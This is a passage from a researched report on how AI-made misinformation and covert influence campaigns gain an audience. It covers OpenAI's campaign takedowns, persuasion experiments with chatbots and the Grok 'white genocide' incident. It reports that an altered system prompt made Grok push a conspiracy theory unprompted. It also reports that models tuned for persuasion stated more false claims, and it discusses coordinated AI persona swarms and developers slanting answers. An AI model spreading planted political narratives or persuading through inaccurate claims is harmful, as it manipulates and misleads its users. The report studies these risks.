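Almost all of this evidence is about pictures and videos. CONVEX leaves out text-only posts, and only two of Full Fact's 112 cases featured text from a chatbot. About 760 of the AI-made posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied had no media attached, and some of those linked to a fake video elsewhere.

AI-written text is missing from the studies' AI-made category because people can rarely recognize it. Full Fact most often identified AI content by a visual or audible glitch, such as a soldier with three hands, and it found watermarks in 36 cases. Written misinformation usually has no such glitch or watermark. A Community Note on a false post written by a chatbot will probably say that the claim is false without mentioning AI, so researchers will count the post as ordinary misinformation. The studies therefore compare recognizable AI-made content with a group that contains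 an unknown amount of AI-written text.

That amount could be large. In the posts about the 2024 election that Chen and colleagues studied, their software flagged a much smaller percentage of texts than of images. But there were about ten times as many texts, so it flagged roughly 340,000 texts, many of them possibly false alarms, and 275,000 images. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the reach of AI-written posts with that of similar posts by people.

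These studies cannot show how far AI-written falsehoods travel compared with human-written ones. The companies that run the models have better evidence for some users, because they can compare what an account generated with what later appeared online. OpenAI has done this for covert campaigns, many of which use its models mainly to write text.

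## How covert campaigns that use AI obtain an audience

A covert influence campaign hides who is behind it, so its sponsor can't use any audience it already has. A government ministry may have a million followers, but an account it creates to pose as an American mother starts with none. OpenAI exposed 30 covert campaigns in the two and a half years up to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These cases are useful because OpenAI can see what the operators generated with its models and then search for it online.

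### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo proposed it in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, in *The Breakout Scale*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a campaign changed anyone's mind, so Nimmo based the scale on things they can observe as soon as a post appears.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
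| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

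The scale doesn't count viewers. A video with ten million views would stay in Category One if all of them came from one community on one platform. A claim that only a few thousand people saw could reach Category Five if a well-known politician repeated it. The fake video of a Conservative MP defecting got about 2,000 views, but it would score far higher than that number suggests because it came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

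By definition, a campaign can't reach Category Four or Five without help from a news outlet or a prominent person. Finding that every campaign in those categories had such help therefore wouldn't be evidence that the spreader matters more than the content.

### Fake accounts with no audience

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) describes the first five campaigns that the company reported and rates none of them above Category Two. Many later campaigns have rated no higher. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In the first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans on X and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, using AI-written comments, AI-made images and links to real news stories. In the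 second, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators posted comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy.

OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the first campaign beyond the operators' own activity, even though many Americans were worried about its subject, electricity prices. A lack of followers would be enough to explain this, though the posts may also have been dull. OpenAI put the second campaign in Category One. It checked a group of accounts linked to that campaign, all of which were recent and had few or no followers.

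Fake accounts can repost each other without reaching anyone. If 20 fake accounts with no followers repost a message from another fake account, the cascade has size 21 and a reach of roughly zero. Under the branching formula, a campaign that starts with no audience gets no views, however shareable its posts are. It needs an outside source of viewers, such as the platform's recommendations.

The same thing happened to an earlier campaign from China, which posted about the South China Sea, Hong Kong and US politics. Often only the operators' own accounts replied to its posts or reposted them, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025). One operator criticized Hong Kong's pro-democracy politicians from one account and then praised them from another, presumably to make the conversation look real. OpenAI rated this campaign Category Two. Part of the network kept posting on X after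 OpenAI banned the operators from ChatGPT.

Researchers outside the AI companies have reached similar conclusions. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, reviewed well-documented campaigns and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the campaigns still had limited ability to reach real audiences. For example, the Russian campaign Doppelgänger copied the websites of the *Washington Post* and Fox News but got little engagement beyond people who were already pro-Kremlin.

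But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found that much of the content was bad, with poor grammar, garbled text and stiff synthetic presenters. These campaigns lacked both good content and an audience, so we can't tell which problem made them fail.

Engagement with a campaign's own posts can also understate its reach. The operators of CopyCop, another Russian campaign, created more than 200 websites in 2025, but their posts got minimal engagement. Yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the campaign had very high visibility. Both findings could be right if most people saw the claims somewhere other than in the campaign's own posts.

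### A small following and one popular video

The operators of "Stop News", a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain, did slightly better. They came back after OpenAI exposed the campaign in October 2024. They used ChatGPT to write video scripts and translate them into French, and other companies' tools to make an AI newsreader. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives some figures for the results.

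| Account | Followers | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Main X account for Africa | 172 | No post got more than four retweets |
| TikTok channel | About 1,900 | 56 videos, averaging 105 likes |
| YouTube channel | About 1,900 | 50 videos, averaging 5,100 views |

The most viewed video got 63,300 views, about 33 for every follower of the channel. OpenAI saw no sign that people had re-shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them, so most of the views probably came from the platform's recommendations, unless somebody bought them.

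The most viewed video got more than 700 times as many views as the least viewed, which got 87. Follower counts can't explain a gap that large between videos from the same small operation. Subject, timing and luck could all have contributed. This is a minor exception to the rule that reach depends on who posts, but even the most viewed video got very few views for a campaign meant to influence opinion in several countries.

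OpenAI originally rated Stop News Category Three, largely because British websites seemed to have formed partnerships with it. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two after VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had apparently exploited technical flaws to add their material to the sites without the owners' knowledge.

### Borrowing an audience

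Some operators look for an institution or a publication that people already trust. The table compares three such campaigns, all exposed in 2026.

| Campaign | Rating | What carried its claims | Main use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Burke Institute | Low Three | Social media accounts and Telegram channels | Writing posts that promoted the institute |
| Dark Clark | Five | Schools, news outlets and a politician | Writing reports to superiors |
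| Bogus Bylines, articles | Four | Small and medium-sized online outlets | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Two | Social media comments | Writing the comments |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a group of experts in Israel. Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute's "sovereignty index," which praised Russia and criticized Western countries. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Investigators checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

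The list also included three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had not heard of the institute. Jessica Brandt reports this in the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* and judges the campaign's reach modest. Using the names of Fukuyama and other experts might have made people more inclined to believe the site, but it didn't bring in those experts' readers, so the operators still had to find people to visit it.

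OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the other two campaigns. In "Dark Clark", Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They told their superiors that they had created an email address that seemed to belong to an education authority in Lima, Peru, and used it to instruct schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

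A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event did take place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who profess support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the highest rating it had given any campaign, because of this response.

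The campaign reached its audience without a large social media account. School staff obeyed an email because they thought it came from the education authority, news outlets covered a school event that had really happened, and a politician reacted to the coverage. The spreaders' positions mattered at every step, but so did the subject, because a Polish newspaper would hardly have been interested in a school event about a figure whom Poles didn't hate.

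The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims drew fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. An official denial can also tell people about a claim they had never heard. AI probably mattered most to Dark Clark in making these fakes, because people won't take a leaked document seriously unless it looks real. But the operators used ChatGPT mostly for other tasks, and generating fake material was a small part of their use.

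People did much of the rest of the work. The operators ran a research center under the false name Mia Clark and hired local researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The center published more than 60 articles (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). In some of their reports, the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for things they had no part in, so OpenAI warned against taking these reports at face value.

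The operators of the "Bogus Bylines" campaign, who were probably Iranian, invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch their articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, although only some would have seen any given article.

The same operators posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which got few likes, views or replies. The articles and comments in Bogus Bylines are the closest thing in these reports to an experiment on how much the route to an audience matters. The operators and the AI company were the same, and the subjects overlapped, but the articles rated Four and the comments Two. The comparison isn't clean, because a long article differs from a comment in more than where it appears, and because media placement raises a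 campaign's rating by definition.

Bot Mutiny reports that, across all 30 campaigns, OpenAI found that those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. People who can plant stories in newspapers may have more money and skill than people who post comments in bulk, so media placement may not explain the whole difference.

Unlike most amplifiers, editors normally read a submission before deciding whether to publish it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to accept, which they would have found much harder a few years earlier. If so, better content gave them access to those outlets' readers, which is an exception to the argument that AI helps with production and not with distribution. The exception doesn't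 cover every article, because one of the fake journalists posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

### Buying an audience

Operators with enough money can buy advertising instead. *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) documents a covert campaign that began in October 2023 and was still running three years later. Its advertisements and videos promoted a conspiracy theory that Qatar is deliberately replacing Europe's white population through immigration.

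Jones and Dsouza counted 533 million exposures in 30 countries and estimated a total of 831 million after allowing for advertisements missing from the archives. These figures combine impressions, video views and platforms' own estimates of reach, so the number of people reached must be much smaller. Even so, the campaign's reach was far greater than that of the others. Its 1,473 Facebook advertisements reached an average of about 64,000 people each, slightly more than the number of views Stop News got for its most successful video.

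A commercial tracker recorded 262 million impressions and $1.59 million in spending on 17 of the campaign's pages, or about $6 per thousand impressions. At this price, the 63,300 views of the Stop News video would have cost around $380. The real price may have been higher, since the recorded spending is probably incomplete, but buying views was clearly cheap for a government.

As far as is known, AI's role was limited to supplying some of the content, such as parody songs that presented Muslims' presence in Europe as a conquest. The campaign also used slogans and pictures of historical conquests. People saw the content mainly because the campaign paid for advertisements, and the same money could have promoted songs by human musicians. This is the clearest case of reach that doesn't depend on followers or on how much people want to share a message. A platform could have prevented much of that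 reach by refusing the advertisements.

### Building an audience over time

Operators can also create accounts that people choose to follow. One of the people behind the Burke Institute campaign used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. The campaign's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts. Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, though some people may follow several channels and some followers may be fake.

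The largest audience of this kind in Graphika's review belonged to Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting China. Its operators had published more than 4,500 videos with AI voiceovers by 2023, and the channels gathered 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views, or about 27,000 views per video. But Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the videos failed to gain real engagement. Some of the views may have been fake, or many people may have watched without commenting.

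The operators of Data Center Bandwagon planned to build an audience. A report that they edited with ChatGPT recommended creating believable personas on Facebook, starting with posts about lifestyle and current affairs, testing which topics and formats worked, and buying advertisements. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They had not built a meaningful audience by the time OpenAI banned them.

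Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, used a simulation to compare three tactics of fake accounts: infiltrating a community by getting real people to follow them, flooding it with posts, and deceiving it by making poor-quality messages more appealing. Infiltration was the most likely to make such messages go viral, and flooding made the damage worse. Targeting influential people did less damage than seeking followers more widely. The three tactics correspond roughly to network position, volume and shareability, so the result supports the view that position matters most. However, this is a simulated result, and in real life appealing posts are one way to gain followers.

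With AI, infiltration could take much less labor. Suppose one person can maintain ten convincing accounts, each of which has 500 real followers after a year. A team of 20 would then have 200 accounts and at most 100,000 followers. If AI agents let the same team run 5,000 accounts equally well, it could have up to 2.5 million followers. Many people would follow more than one account, and platforms would remove some of the accounts, but AI would still be helping the campaign distribute content as well as produce it.

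In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about "swarms" of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. These agents could join a community, learn what its members like and agree with each other in front of them. A swarm that got into a close-knit group might have the same advantage as the groups of ten starters in Watts and Dodds's later simulations.

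*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) is a forecast. It defines a swarm as a coordinated system of AI agents that keep partly persistent identities, share information, adapt to responses and pursue a common objective with some autonomy. It distinguishes swarms from networks of fake personas that people largely direct. As of October 2026, the components of a swarm existed, but nobody had shown that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. The campaigns that OpenAI described, in which people asked for batches of comments, seem closer to the networks directed by people.

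Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claim that it uses AI to profile people and write messages tailored to them. The documents are some evidence of intent to run such campaigns, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had not seen compelling evidence of one by November 2025.

The Breakout Scale might not register such a campaign, if one exists. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a business had used Claude models to run fake personas that promoted political views for paying clients. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that researchers need new ways to evaluate campaigns built on relationships and membership of communities. An operator who spends six months using a persona to befriend 200 people in a local group would get a low rating because the effort's reach is tiny, but its success depends on who those people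 are and how much they trust the persona.

### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

Most of these cases don't show what would have happened if the campaign hadn't used AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) came closer by studying nearly 23,000 articles from one site, DCWeekly, before and after it adopted AI. The site belonged to a Russian-backed network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023.

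ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that a Russian propaganda site doubled its output of disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects after its operators adopted AI tools. Wack and colleagues had people read articles from before and after the change and found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The study is good evidence that AI can increase production without making the articles less convincing. But the operators may also have changed other things when they started using AI, such as their budget or goals, and the study had no similar site without AI for comparison.

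Wack and colleagues tested three outcomes, but reach wasn't one of them, so their results are compatible with a large increase in reach or with none. If a site has 5,000 regular readers who each read two articles a day, doubling the number of articles gives them more to choose from but doesn't add readers. Doubling would increase reach more if the articles circulated separately, because each one would be another chance to attract an amplifier or do well in a ranked feed. A wider range of subjects could also bring in people who weren't interested in the old ones.

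### How far to trust the ratings

An AI developer can report only the campaigns it catches on its own models. Operators often use several companies' products. Those behind Stop News did, and OpenAI couldn't establish which tools had made their videos. A Russian network called Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to an investigation that Lautman cites. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers may never appear in these reports. OpenAI says that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasizes running models this way.

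The campaigns that developers catch are unlikely to be typical. The accounts in the Nine–emdash Line campaign were easy to identify because they used stock photographs and default usernames. More careful operators are harder to find and may also be better at getting an audience, in which case the published cases make such campaigns look less effective than they are. But a campaign that becomes popular is more likely to attract investigators, which can make the published cases look more effective than most.

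Low reach may also result from early detection. Nimmo said in June 2025 that OpenAI had largely disrupted the latest campaigns in their early stages and that they hadn't reached large audiences (KPBS, 2025). An account that OpenAI stops after two months might have found an audience in two years. But Stop News had been running for at least ten months when OpenAI counted 172 followers on its main X account.

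OpenAI also has an interest in reporting low impact, since it sells ChatGPT and would rather not have helped a successful propaganda campaign. It had a more direct stake in the two Chinese cases, because one campaign attacked the data centers it depends on and the other was linked to accounts that attacked OpenAI itself. It might therefore have been tempted to exaggerate foreign involvement in the opposition to data centers, but it reported that neither campaign had gained much authentic engagement.

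Outsiders can check some of these judgments because the Breakout Scale relies on public evidence. Stop News's rating changed because of outside research, and Graphika reached a similar overall conclusion from publicly visible engagement. Graphika's review isn't fully independent, however, because it drew partly on cases published by AI companies and platforms. Dark Clark's Category Five rating suggests that OpenAI doesn't give every campaign a low score, although OpenAI stressed that the operators mostly used AI to make familiar work easier.

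Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 includes cases that are hard to rate in this way. DiResta (2026) recounts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude to help write a doctrine for influence campaigns and organize the Supreme Leader's funeral, while a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles in bulk. These cases are hard to rate because a doctrine has no view count and state media already have an audience. In such cases, AI could make a campaign more effective without any post that a researcher could trace to the model.

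DiResta judges that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

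## Persuasion per reader, and chatbots that reach people directly

A campaign's influence depends on how much its messages change the people who see them, as well as on how many people see them:

total influence = people reached × average change per person

| Message | People reached | Share who change their minds | Minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Ten times as persuasive, with a tenth of the reach | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
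| A tenth as persuasive, with ten times the reach | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

A tenfold gain in either reach or persuasiveness per reader makes up for a tenfold loss in the other, so in principle a propagandist could do as well by writing better as by finding a bigger audience. But tenfold gains in reach are much more common. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average. Views of the Stop News videos varied by that much. In the largest contest between AI and human persuaders so far, the AI models were less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people.

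Allen, Watts and Rand calculated how persuasive links about COVID vaccines on Facebook were per view and how many people saw them, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation put people off vaccination more per view than unflagged links did. But many more people saw unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines, such as one about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination. They estimated that the unflagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, and the flagged ones by 0.05.

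### Why a persuasive message may not spread

People often share a post because they already agree with it. A cartoon mocking a politician can circulate among the politician's opponents without changing anyone's mind, while a careful article may convince many readers who don't repost it.

Suppose the cartoon and the article each reach 10,000 people directly. The cartoon has an *r* of 0.8 and changes the mind of one viewer in 1,000, while the article has an *r* of 0.23 and changes the mind of one reader in 100. Under the branching formula, the cartoon gets 50,000 views and changes 50 minds, while the article gets about 13,000 views and changes about 130.

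Some evidence suggests that changing people's minds and getting them to act take different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero.

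Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Reposting is probably more like signing a petition than changing one's mind, so we should expect many widely shared posts to persuade few people. But the researchers didn't measure sharing, and eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### What the experiments found

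*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns, wrote down the main claim of each, and had GPT-3, a model that is now very outdated, write new articles on the same subjects. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

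| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| An article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles, written from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

With a little human help, then, even GPT-3 could match professional propagandists. The increases look enormous partly because few people can have had a firm opinion on Saudi funding for the wall before reading about it. The survey also asked for their opinion right after they had read the article, and the study reports no later follow-up. (Readers of DCWeekly likewise found its articles about as persuasive after the site adopted AI as before.)

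Conversations with a language model persuade people more than short messages written by one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A 200-word message written by a model moved people by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10.

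Supplying a lot of information was the most effective of eight strategies, ahead of storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared this would be AI's main advantage. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024.

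But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its factual claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model optimized in every way they tested would move people's opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more false things but persuaded people no better. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good facts when they have to produce 20 in ten minutes. But people didn't discount the false claims either. In a later study by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to.

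That study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human experts in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

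The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. A social media post or comment has no room for 294 words, so AI's advantage over a skilled human writer may be much smaller there.

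Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in December 2025 in which chatbots argued for or against candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. PsyPost reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. About 2,300 people took part in the American experiment, and the effects were larger in the other two countries, according to Particle's *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics.

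*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with existing campaign methods in two experiments with 10,417 people. Claude models were about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements.

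Much of the effect fades in every study that followed people up.

| Experiment | Effect right after the conversation | Share of the effect left later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 10 points out of 100 | 36–42% after one month |
| Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, US voters | Nearly 4 points out of 100 | About a third after some weeks |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, first experiment | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 57% after five weeks |
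| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 12.9 points out of 100 | 14% after five to ten months |

The last study has the longest follow-up, and by then its 12.9-point effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Someone who wants to change opinions by election day therefore has to reach people shortly before it or repeatedly, and both require access to an audience.

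### When nobody pays the audience

The researchers recruited nearly all these people through survey companies and paid them to take part. In the contest with the debaters, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and participants earned about £12 an hour. These experiments measure average change per person well, but they can't measure reach, meaning how many people a propagandist could get to read an article or talk to a chatbot.

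Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people's attention, and estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy more advertising but can't easily find more people who want to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

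A campaign in Wisconsin gives some idea of how many people respond when invited to chat with a political AI assistant. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and invited them to question an AI assistant. Just over 10,000, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* adds that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

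If each of these conversations moved a voter by four points, as in Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' American experiment, the average change across everyone who got a text would be less than 0.04 points. The texts themselves may have mattered more. Northeastern Global News reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterm elections. The same effect on 1.1 million people would bring out about 2,750 extra voters, even if none of them talked to the assistant. Neither report on the Wisconsin campaign estimates how many votes it changed, and Taylor won easily.

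A better test would randomly choose who talks with a chatbot and measure the results outside a survey. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a plan to do this on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections, though the AI would be used to reduce belief in election conspiracies rather than to win votes.

### A speaker that doesn't need followers

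The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to find people and persuade them to reply, as the Wisconsin group did, because its users start the conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The chatbots' answers reach them without an originator, an amplifier or a cascade, so a study of reposts would miss this audience.

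Suppose a chatbot has 300 million weekly users and 1% of them ask it about a disputed political question. If its developer slants the answers enough to move each of these three million people by one point, the total shift in one week is 75 times that of 10,000 conversations that each move someone by four points. A slant much weaker than any in the experiments could still matter, because the audience is so large and many of the same people come back the next week.

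This gives developers a power that the propagandists in OpenAI's reports never had. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) are generally skeptical that AI will transform public opinion, because most people pay little attention to politics and lasting changes in opinion are hard to achieve. But they see a risk that governments controlling AI development will build their preferred narratives into the models.

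However, the developer has only partial control over the audience. The developer decides how the chatbot answers a question about immigration, but most users will never ask one. Users can also switch to a competitor or stop believing what they read. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics, and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

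### Grok and "white genocide"

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up a political subject that its users hadn't asked about. Grok has an account on X, and anyone can tag it in a post, often to ask whether something is true. It answers in a public reply.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, for example, Grok's reply turned to the supposed genocide. This went on for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

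xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Musk had himself accused South African politicians of promoting the genocide of white people, but there is no public evidence of who changed the prompt.

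The replies probably reached few people directly. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, puts the number of affected posts in the dozens. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that its replies rarely reached anyone except the user who had tagged it. Their data cover the day of the incident but exclude exchanges with deleted posts, so they probably miss many of the replies about South Africa. Even 100 such replies with 20 viewers each would have reached at most 2,000 people.

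Far more people must have heard about the replies from complaints on X and from the news, which presented them as a malfunction. The replies also probably persuaded few of the people who saw them, because a lecture on South Africa in answer to a question about baseball is obviously a mistake. The direct influence was therefore small by either factor in the formula.

The correction was unusually simple because xAI could stop all new replies by changing one set of instructions, while fact-checkers who debunk a viral picture have to track down every copy. SpaceDaily reported that Grok's existing replies also began to disappear. xAI promised to publish the system prompts, require a review before anyone changed them, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

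These measures didn't prevent another failure in July, when xAI took the bot offline after it praised Hitler, as PolitiFact reported. The company had already blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

A subtler change could have done more harm. If the new instructions had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, the replies would have seemed relevant and fewer people would have noticed a pattern. In a private chat, other users can't see the answer, so they can't add a Community Note or post a correction under it.

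### Does a model have a network position?

A popular chatbot has something like a network position, since millions of people will read its next answers regardless of their content. But that position belongs to the service, not the model behind it.

If xAI had put another company's model behind the @grok account that morning, with the same instructions, the same users would have received similar replies. Someone who gave those instructions to a copy of Grok on a private computer would have been the only person to see the results. A better model can attract more users over time, just as good posts can attract followers, but the audience stays with the service if the model changes.

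Reach therefore depends on the speaker even when the speaker is a chatbot. Controlling the model's output can still help. A propagandist may get around a filter by switching models, but when the chatbot itself is the speaker, changing its output changes what its whole audience reads, and an outsider with an open-weight model can't reach that audience.

The same model can reach its own users directly while also writing text for propagandists to spread. The operators of Stop News used ChatGPT to write their video scripts, but this didn't bring them viewers, because ChatGPT's other users never saw the scripts.

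## What filtering model outputs can and cannot change

The argument that output filters can do little against disinformation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How many people see a message depends mainly on who posts it.
2. An output filter changes what people can post, but not how many followers they have.
3. People who already have an audience can get the blocked content elsewhere.
4. Filtering therefore changes reach very little.

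The first two premises, that followers determine reach and that a filter can't change anyone's followers, don't by themselves show that a filter can't change reach. Whether it can depends almost entirely on how easily people can replace what it blocks.

### Same prompt, different audiences

Propagandists have unintentionally come close to testing whether reach depends mostly on who posts. A ChatGPT user with links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

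The larger account had about 730 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so follower counts can explain most of the gap. The remaining factor of 3.6 could come from feed ranking, luck, or the wording, since the tweets weren't identical. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI, which fits what researchers found on Twitter. Follower counts explain less on ranked feeds, where unknown pages have reached millions of viewers. They also explain less about a year of posting than about a single post, because good content can build an audience over time.

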